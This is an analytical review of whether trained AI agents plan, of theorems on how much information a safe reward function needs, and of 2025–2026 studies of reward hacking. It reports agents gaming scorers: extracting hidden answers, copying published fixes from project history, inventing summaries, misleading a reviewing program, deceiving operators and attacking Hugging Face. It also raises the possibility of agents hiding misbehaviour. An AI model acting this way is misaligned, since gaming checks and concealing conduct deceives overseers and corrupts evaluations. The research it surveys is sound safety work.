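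In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. It could update its memory several times before each move. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which one would expect from a planner but not from a fixed set of reflexes. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with a network of only 1.29 million parameters. They found that in difficult positions it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute.

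Bush and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would later step onto each square of the board and the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a map of the network's planned route. The map improved as the network went on computing, and the researchers could steer the player onto a different route by writing that route into the activity.

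The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time. They emerged at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra computing time. The researchers found something that predicted the network's later actions, and changing it changed those actions. This is much better evidence of planning than a high score.

It supports Barnett and Gillen's claim that training for results can produce planning even if nobody builds it in, but it doesn't show that planning was the only way to succeed. The network also practised on a huge number of levels with the same rules, so its plans had to work for new arrangements of boxes and walls but not for new kinds of obstacles.

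### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing that. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A stored sequence of actions is useless in a game the player has never seen, and long trial and error lowers the score even if the player eventually wins.

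People can solve all of the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5 percent at the release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard setup. So within six months, it was out of date to argue that AI models can't handle unfamiliar games.

The scores are weaker evidence of how the models do it. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The model was the same, so at least 37 points of its score depended on the software around it. A system that keeps better track of its experiments might be planning better, or it might only be avoiding mistakes it has already made. Practice on similar games could also have given a model general habits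 for exploring them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change a game's rules partway through and see how quickly the model adjusts, or find plans inside the model and alter them, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player.

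## When a capable planner does worse than random action

An AI that plans well can do worse than one that acts at random if its goal differs even slightly from what its designer wants. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states in which we can calculate how much worse. The agent earns nothing in the first state, loses 1 for each step in the second, and earns a large reward $M$ in the third, which then returns it to the first. At each step it can stay or try to move on. Moves out of the second state always succeed, but moves out of the first succeed only with a small probability $\epsilon$.

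Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the first state and one in each of the others, so it earns 19 in about 102 steps. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to get close to the third state, and so writes a reward function that gives 1 for the second state instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full circuit earns 21 in the same time, while waiting in the second state earns 1 on every step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore waits there forever.

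| Behaviour | True reward per step |
|---|---|
| Plans for the true reward | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random between staying and moving | 0.09 |
| Never leaves the first state | 0 |
| Plans for the proxy | −1 |

No behaviour in this world does worse than −1. The designer mistakenly rewarded a means as if it were an end. For any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, the agent gets stuck once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

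Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They calculate how much information a reward function must contain about its designer's preferences before a capable agent can safely maximize it.

### Uninformed policies and unrelated goals

In this model, an outcome $o$ is a record of everything the agent goes on to observe. A policy $\pi$ leads to $o$ with probability $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$, and $r^*(o)$ is how good the designer considers $o$, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Both $\rho^*$ and $r^*$ are uncertain at the start, and all the values below are averages over that uncertainty.

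An uninformed policy is one that somebody picks without knowing anything further about the world or the preferences. The value of the best one is

$$V_0 = \max_\pi E\left[\sum_o \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o)\right].$$

An uninformed policy doesn't have to act at random. Leaving a car parked, for example, is an uninformed policy that harms nobody, whereas steering it at random is disastrous.

The second quantity, $\overline V$, is what the designer gets from an agent that knows exactly how the world works but maximizes a reward function that carries no information about $r^*$. The third, $\hat V$, is what the designer gets when the same agent maximizes $\hat r$, the proxy the designer wrote. The paper assumes that $\overline V$ is lower than $V_0$, so pursuing an unrelated goal skilfully is worse for the designer than acting at random. The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies between $\overline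 V$ and $V_0$, and the outcome counts as a catastrophe if $\hat V$ falls below $V^\dagger$.

The paper's example is an agent that writes software for a power grid. If it acts at random, it will hardly ever produce a change that the engineers accept, so the worst likely result is a minor disruption. Suppose instead that the agent is competent, and that its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

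A designer who foresaw this failure could forbid it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy accept that designers can usually patch a reward function against a failure they have identified, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How many bits a safe reward function needs

The answer depends on how reliably a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy reaches it, averaged over the worlds the agent might find itself in:

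$$p_{\text{att}}(o) = E\left[\sup_\pi \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\right].$$

Let $\overline\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated goal, and let $\text{Bern}(p)$ stand for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Theorem 1 says that if $\hat V \ge V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{KL}\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

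The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. The theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the preferences are independent of what is attainable.

The paper explains the result with a toy case, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1, the rest are unsafe and worth 0, each outcome is attainable with probability 1/1,000, and 90 percent of policies are safe. Then $V_0$ is 0.9. An agent with an unrelated goal picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety, so $\overline V$ is 0.01.

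We can picture attainability as a draw. Every outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000, the world draws one label, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent sees which label came up and goes for the attainable outcome that the proxy rates highest. But the designer has to write the proxy before the draw, so the proxy needs a good favourite for every label. Without any information, a favourite is safe one time in 100. Making it safe every time takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits per label. For a threshold of 0.5, the requirement is

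$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

per label, and about 2,330 bits for all 1,000. (The designer can't save by concentrating on some of the labels. Full information about 500 of them and none about the rest takes about 3,320 bits.)

The figure for one label has the same form as the Fano bound for the lock with a new code every time. The total is so much larger because the designer has to prepare for 1,000 cases when only one will arise. This also explains why adding "and harms nobody" to the conditions for a successful plan seemed to require little extra selection. That calculation counted the selection needed on a single occasion, by a process that could already identify harmless plans.

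The general proof doesn't use labels. If no outcome's attainability is above 1/1,000, the agent reaches its first choice at most once in 1,000 tries on average, and the same limit applies to its second and third choices. At best, its results are spread over its top 1,000 choices, so those choices must meet the threshold on average, and the designer has to supply information about all of them. The term $\overline\sigma/2$ accounts for negative rewards, which the proof replaces with zero.

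An appendix relates these bits to the length of an actual message from designer to agent. A message of fixed length needs at least as many bits as the theorem requires. If the length can vary, the average message could be shorter, but by at most 13 bits when the theorem requires 2,330.

### Whether 290 megabytes is a lot

Attainability has far more effect on the result than the rarity of safe outcomes does. For a threshold of 0.5, the minimum is:

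| Highest attainability of any outcome | $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.01$ | $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 8,970 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) | 9 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome includes every future prompt, log and piece of data. The designer would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of such outcomes, which would take millions or billions of terabytes to specify.

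The theorem supports that figure only with a further claim. It counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depend on the share of outcomes that are safe, rather than the bits needed to write an outcome down. Picking out each one would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible strings of data, because nearly all such strings are gibberish that no power grid would log. But gibberish is also unattainable, and the theorem assumes that attainable outcomes are no likelier to be safe than the others.

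A person's judgment of which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train their proxies supply at most 90,000 bits. That is enough for the first row of the table but far too few for the second, which requires 290 megabytes, or 2.3 billion bits. At one comparison per second, one person would need 74 years to supply that many, and a million people would need 39 minutes. It would take longer in practice because people disagree and many of their choices are predictable from earlier ones.

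Language models also learn from text, and developers have terabytes of it. If a model trains on ten terabytes, the required 290 megabytes of information about the designer's preferences would be only about 0.003 percent of the total. A reward model with 3 billion parameters could store that much, since it takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It is much less clear how much of the text bears on preferences, how much of that is redundant, and how much of it training carries over into the reward function. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a reward function could contain 290 megabytes of relevant information and still be unsafe. On these numbers the requirement is demanding but not obviously out of reach, and nobody has measured the attainability on which it depends.

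### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that each outcome's reward is drawn independently. This rules out generalization, since learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call this a limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The same bound then holds with the attainability of a group in place of that of a single outcome.

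That could greatly reduce the requirement. A group counts as attained if any of its members occurs, so it can be much easier to reach than any single member. Suppose each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the others, and each group contains a billion outcomes. The agent can then reach a given group 63 percent of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 billion bits to under 4.

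The paper argues that generalization is nonetheless unlikely to solve the problem. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that either all outcomes in a group of similar outcomes are attainable or none are. A group is then exactly as attainable as each of its members, so the minimum does not change.

This assumption doesn't fit the power grid well. Engineers can reliably keep the lights on for a year, but nobody could reliably produce one exact log of that year's operation, down to the last sensor reading. But the groups have to be fine enough that all the futures in each one are equally good. "The lights stayed on" is too coarse, because it includes futures in which the agent has locked the engineers out of the control room. The number of bits depends on how many such distinctions matter, which the theorem doesn't specify.

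*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning using a different model, which doesn't assume independent rewards. It supposes developers can test how often an AI's values disagree with ours across all states of a finite world. The AI passes if the rate is low enough, and then optimizes without limit. If people consider no state perfect, a test that allows even one error will pass some AI that drives the world to its worst state.

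One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate it 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI could agree on the first three states but rate the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are over a million configurations, and the AI could be right about all but one of them.

The prospects improve if people consider many states perfect. Suppose they give 300,000 of those configurations the top score of 1 and the rest a range of lower scores. An AI that is certain to end up in a worst state must rate all 300,000 below 1, because it might otherwise choose a perfect one. It must also be wrong about at least one other configuration, for example by rating a crash above all the ordinary ones, which makes at least 300,001 errors. Many of these errors are necessary because the scale has a maximum, so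 the AI cannot rate a crash above a perfect state. Cross and colleagues also show only that at least one proxy that passes the test is catastrophic, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy average over possible preferences, so their theorem covers what usually happens, but only in worlds that meet its conditions.

### A moderate amount of optimization

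Limiting how hard the agent optimizes can make even a poor proxy useful. This is the paper's "Goldilocks' Law". The agent maximizes its proxy reward with the same KL penalty that developers use for language models, but its starting point is a uniform random choice among the best uninformed policies. The optimization pressure $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. By Theorem 3, for any number of bits $K$ above zero, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most $K$ bits that lets the agent do better than $V_0$ at some $\lambda$. The only condition is some chance that the best uninformed policies turn out not to be equally good.

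The proxy in the proof is the true reward multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus independent random noise. If $\eta$ is small enough, the proxy carries almost no information. But as $\lambda$ rises from zero, the true value initially grows at a positive rate, equal to $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. For instance, if one of two policies turns out to be worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and even a very noisy proxy makes the better one slightly more likely to be chosen.

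An invented example shows both the gain and the later collapse. Half the time, the starting policy does nothing, which is worth 0.5 and has a proxy reward of 0. Almost as often, it makes a small improvement, worth 0.6, with a proxy reward of 1. One time in 1,000, it does something catastrophic, worth 0, with a proxy reward of 2.

| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
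| Average true value | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall in their language models, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a high proxy reward as a sign of genuine quality early in training but not later. Theorem 3 guarantees only the rise. It doesn't identify a safe $\lambda$ or give the size of the improvement, which may be tiny. The proof also relies on independent noise, which real proxies don't have.

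The condition on the starting policies matters too. For a power grid, the single best uninformed policy may be to leave the software alone. The penalty then rules out every other policy, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. The proof's calculation works from any other starting distribution, but it guarantees improvement only over that distribution, which might itself be worse than doing nothing.

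### Where the gap comes from

None of the three theorems shows that pursuing an unrelated goal is worse than acting at random. The toy case assumes that policies are safe more often than outcomes are. Without that difference, no threshold could lie between the two rates, and Theorem 1 would imply nothing about catastrophe.

The argument that a capable planner can do worse than random action depends on the world already suiting us. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives three reasons why the existing world suits us better than an arbitrary one: people have spent a long time improving it, they are still improving it, and evolution fitted our preferences to our surroundings, which is why we want oxygen on a planet that has it. A clumsy agent leaves most of this world in place, whereas a capable agent with other goals could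 replace it.

The follow-up also changes the two reference points. The "baseline value" is what people get if nobody deploys an agent. The "orthogonal value" is what they get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. An agent is more catastrophic the further it moves the outcome from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. Suppose a house and its contents have a baseline value of 100 and an orthogonal value of 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might leave a value of 99, undoing 1 percent of the benefit, while a robot that turns the house into raw material for something else undoes all of it.

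Marklund and colleagues prefer this scale to one that runs down to the worst possible outcome, because an indifferent AI should do less harm than a malicious one. They compare the indifferent AI to people who cut down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture would be.

Their definition of "unrelated" requires the simplest distribution over courses of events that is independent of human preferences, meaning the one with the shortest program. In Python, a uniform draw over all possible states is very simple, and so is remaining forever in one easily described state. These could have different values, though for most purposes both would be far worse than the world as it is. They say that the orthogonal value is "typically far worse" than the baseline and support this with examples, including one from Minecraft. The examples make the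 gap more plausible, but it remains an assumption about the world.

The three reasons also cast doubt on the assumption that preferences are independent of what is attainable. In the model, most policies can be harmless, but the full set of outcomes a skilled agent can reach can't favour the ones we like. Yet if we evolved to want what was already here, that set probably does favour us to some extent. People also deliberately make bad outcomes harder to reach, for example by fitting a mechanical breaker that no software can override. An agent that pursued an unrelated goal would then do less damage than the theorem implies.

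The opposite could also be true, since wrecking something is usually easier than building it. The assumption looks most reasonable for an agent so capable that our precautions and our evolutionary history don't restrict it much, but we can't tell from the theorem how capable that is.

### Asking instead of specifying

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy propose two ways to reduce the risk. One is to limit the agent's capability, either by keeping it close to a base policy or stopping its training early. They interpret both restrictions as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment, and acknowledge that they also reduce what it can achieve.

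They also propose letting the reward function change. The theorems apply to an agent whose objective is fixed before it learns about the world. If the objective can change afterwards, the designer can correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about preferences from the world itself. Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well.

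In the toy case, once the designer knows which of the 1,000 labels has come up, they only have to point to the first safe outcome on the list of attainable ones. This takes about 8 bits on average, whereas specifying an objective in advance takes at least 2,330 bits, even for an agent that is safe only half the time. The advance objective takes more bits because it has to cover every contingency, including the many that never arise.

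This depends on the designer recognizing a safe outcome when the agent describes it, and on the agent asking before it does something irreversible, and neither is guaranteed. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which a user asks an AI to improve their fitness. The reward is based on heart rate, sleep and steps, using a formula that changes gradually in response to the user's satisfaction. But satisfaction is also a proxy, and an AI could raise it by misleading the user. Such feedback reduces the number of bits needed in advance only if it reflects what the user would think on seeing the whole outcome.

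The paper claims that its results apply to any objective that current industrial AI development produces. That claim is too strong unless those objectives, and the environments where AI systems pursue them, meet the theorems' conditions. Many deployed systems also don't explicitly maximize anything. Developers typically train them with reinforcement learning, stop early and freeze the parameters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recognize this and leave to future work the question of when such a system is safe. The answer depends partly on whether training has produced a planner that acts as if it had a fixed objective, and partly on how hard that planner optimizes.

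## What routes AI agents have taken to their goals

Developers often score an AI agent's work automatically, for example by running tests on the code it writes. Such a scorer accepts some routes that the task's author would reject. Researchers call taking one of these routes reward hacking or specification gaming. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that capable agents often do this when the scorer allows it, but the rate ranges from zero to over three-quarters depending on the model and the task.

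### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

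The time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also doesn't think the model can do 270-hour tasks, since other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggest it is not far more capable than other leading models.

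The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows that many of the model's passes on long tasks met the scorer's criteria without doing what its author intended. We can't infer from the gap how many such routes exist, because a single flaw can create a huge number of them. Suppose that the ten-fork maze has an open window three particular turns from the start, off the route to the exit, and that the scorer only checks whether the walker is outside. All 128 sequences that begin with those three turns now pass, as does the one that leads to the exit. Getting out at random is now improbable by about 3 bits instead of 10, and 128 of the 129 passing sequences use the window.

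In a maze with twenty forks, reaching the exit at random is improbable by 20 bits, but reaching the window is still improbable by only 3. Lengthening a task makes the intended route less probable without making an early flaw harder to reach. This may be one reason cheating matters so much on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents had cheated in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

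That percentage measures how often a successful route was one the author didn't want. Most such routes harm nobody, so the percentage differs from the share of successful plans that do harm, a similar figure that Bensinger's argument depends on.

### How often agents take an unintended route

Scale AI's *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind. It examined 3,810 runs that had passed one of five benchmarks. The researchers counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly chose a concrete way around the test and that this affected the grade. AI judges applied this definition. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31.

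Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro, which gives an agent a software project and a problem to fix. In most violations there, the agent found the fix that the project's programmers had later written, which was still in the project's recorded history. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one passing run was a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
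|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The recent drop is partly due to which tasks the models passed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent, so most of the drop remains. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the test setups differed in whether agents could reach the project history or the internet.

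How often an agent hacks depends as much on the opportunity the task gives it as on the model. On another benchmark in the audit, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues report no model with a hacking rate above 13 percent. They also cite METR's 2025 results for OpenAI's o3, which hacked in 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7 percent on HCAST. One possible reason is that the agent could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks once, with no instruction to hack. They hacked in 105 of the 646 sessions, or 16 percent, but the rate was 30.5 percent on tasks that involved a research pipeline and 2.9 percent on more specific ones. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking in runs on problems from the mathematics contest AIME 2025.

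In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in each of three machine-learning tasks to see what agents do when one is available but unnecessary. In one task, an agent must predict a number for each record from 50 measurements. Each record is also labeled with a user or device, and the same labels appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up a user's past average instead of learning how the measurements relate to the number. This raises its score on the public test but doesn't help on a hidden test with new users.

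Seven agents took a shortcut in 57.1 percent of judged runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76 percent, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 21 percent. The Kimi figure is misleading because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 47 percent.

The definition of reward hacking can change the result considerably. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures it by how much worse an agent's program does on hidden tests than on visible ones. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But a weak programmer who honestly builds parts that don't work together would also show a gap, so this measure can't distinguish an exploit from poor work. Luo and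 colleagues' definition is better for identifying the route an agent chose, though it misses any violation whose intent isn't evident from the record.

### Looking for an answer that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed opportunities to cheat and counted agents' attempts to find one. Gui deleted all later versions from the project history, blocked the internet and allowed the agents only to read files. Nine models each tried 20 hard programming tasks three times. Any search for later versions or for the answer itself counted as reward hacking, whether or not it could succeed.

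Nearly every model made such attempts, and 18 of the 20 tasks drew at least one. The other two tasks were among the easier ones, and one was to correct a malformed email address. Typically, an agent began honestly and started searching when it got stuck. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a fault in the Linux kernel, reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be somewhere in the files. It searched the history, tried the network and searched the rest of the disk before working on the fault itself. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a published fix existed, tried and failed to download it, and then worked out a fix by analysis.

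Gui's count probably includes some honest work. Looking through installed software is a normal way to diagnose a build failure, as Gui acknowledges for one task, and some searches in other tasks could also have been diagnostic.

Luo and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming tools, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model had looked up the published solution in 57 percent of them and searched the project history for it in 9 percent. The same model did only ordinary engineering in Gui's test, but given the audit, Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people reported in earlier ones seems too strong.

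### Familiar shortcuts and stranger ones

People take many of these routes too. Programmers look up published fixes, and researchers sometimes repeat an experiment until it comes out well. Copying an existing fix is often sensible in everyday work, but it defeats the purpose of a test.

METR found that agents often cheated on its hardest tasks "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators or both, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand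 how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

So agents don't reliably keep to routes that people would choose. But they have shown little sign so far of the wider pursuit of resources that Bensinger expects of plans for very hard goals. METR reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete the tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is some evidence against the idea that any capable agent will seek power, but weak evidence about brain emulation, a far harder goal than any in these tests.

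### Runs that stay on the intended route

Most recorded reward hacking does little damage beyond a misleading score. Typically, an agent copies a fix, fits a model to the test questions or invents a summary of a missing article. In BAITBENCH, agents did not take the available reward-hacking shortcut in 42.9 percent of judged runs, and the same agent often took it in one run and ignored it in another. Prasad and colleagues infer that hacking is a tendency developers could change, not a fixed feature of an agent.

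Agents can also succeed honestly after a shortcut is blocked. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which three models had passed a robotics task by downloading an existing description of the robot. Without internet access, the task was much harder but still possible. Each model got three more attempts, and Fable 5 succeeded once by working out the robot's joints from the shapes of its parts.

Closing a shortcut can take more than one try. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task so that agents could no longer read the answer from the project history. The original exploit failed when they replayed it, but one of seven new attempts read a copy of a hidden test that remained elsewhere in the files. After they removed the copy, none of four further attempts found the protected material, and one passed honestly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy allow that designers can fix a flaw once they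 know about it, but Luo and colleagues discovered the remaining copy only by letting agents try again.

Training can reduce the tendency itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including reward hacking, out of other models. Each group of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not on one that the researchers held back.

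For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

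These results show that developers can reduce reward hacking where they can measure it. But the model in the main reward-hacking experiment had only about 2 billion parameters, and the benchmarks are themselves proxies that developers could over-optimize, a risk that Gao and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap because such training appears to be a major cause of reward hacking.

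The automated researchers were AI agents trying to raise a score, and they seldom cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals, for example by disguising a banned plan. The setup may explain much of the low rate, since that program checked each method's code before it ran and the agents never saw the test questions.

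A low rate of misbehavior can also mean that agents have learned to hide it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less. This is a reason for caution about GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero on SWE-Bench Pro. Still, an agent that copies a fix has to open the file that contains it, so a complete record of its actions is harder to fake than its explanation of them.

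### Three explanations of an unintended route

An agent might take an unintended route for several reasons. If asked to "make the tests pass", for example, it might edit the tests because it is pursuing the score and will use whatever raises it, because it is repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, or because it thought the instruction allowed it. Only the first gives a strong reason to expect the agent to find new routes when the old ones are blocked.

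Ambiguous instructions explain some cases. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, an agent has to summarize several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. The agent knows that the checker only looks for an answer in the right format, and some agents invent a summary. When the researchers added an instruction to skip any task the agent couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Most of these agents apparently lacked a clear instruction about what to do instead.

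Clearer instructions helped much less in BAITBENCH. The basic instructions asked agents to improve the public score and didn't mention validity, so an agent might reasonably have thought the shortcut was allowed. In half the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a warning against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping users. The average rate of shortcut use fell only from 60 to 54 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62 to 38 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51 to 59 percent.

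Six of the seven agents also showed awareness of the problem in at least 88 percent of the runs where they hacked, though this could mean only that they named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy, so it may not have recognized that the shortcut was unwanted.

The best evidence for habits comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models and found that the later version exploited its task 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits a habit learned from training that included many coding problems. But part of the increase arose because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

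Some models also hack in much the same way each time. In 22 of the 24 instances of hacking by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in *Open-Endedness Bench*, the agent wrote training examples based on the test questions. A habit would produce this pattern, but so would pursuing the score if the same shortcut was the easiest each time.

Gui thinks the searches for missing answers are a "learned shortcut" that agents acquired in training environments where the answer had leaked. This is plausible, especially since different models used similar sequences of commands. But searching where nothing was left to find doesn't show that agents would search regardless of the result, since they couldn't know the answer was gone until they looked. They also tended to search after an honest attempt had stalled, and to try another place when one search failed, as an agent pursuing the score would.

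These explanations can overlap, since training could also teach an agent to pursue scores in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the hacking comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training produces. A few experiments would help separate the possibilities.

| Change | If the agent pursues the score | If it has a habit | If the instruction was ambiguous |
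|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the route clearly, but leave the scorer unchanged | Continues if it expects to pass | Often continues | Stops |
| Show the agent that the route no longer raises its score | Stops | Continues for a while | Stops |
| Replace the familiar shortcut with an unfamiliar one | Looks for it and uses it | Usually misses it | Uses it only if it seems allowed |
| Retrain without rewarding that shortcut | May use it anyway | Uses it much less | Changes little |

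The BAITBENCH warning is close to the first of these tests, and its small effect suggests that ambiguity is not the main explanation there. Gui could run the second by giving agents convincing evidence that no later version of the project exists and seeing whether they still search for one. The third requires a shortcut unlike anything in training, which is hard for outsiders to check. An agent that can learn unfamiliar games, as in ARC-AGI-3, may be able to find such a shortcut, but that ability is not evidence that it would use it.

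Only developers, and researchers they give access to, can run the fourth test on leading models. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced a given misbehaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
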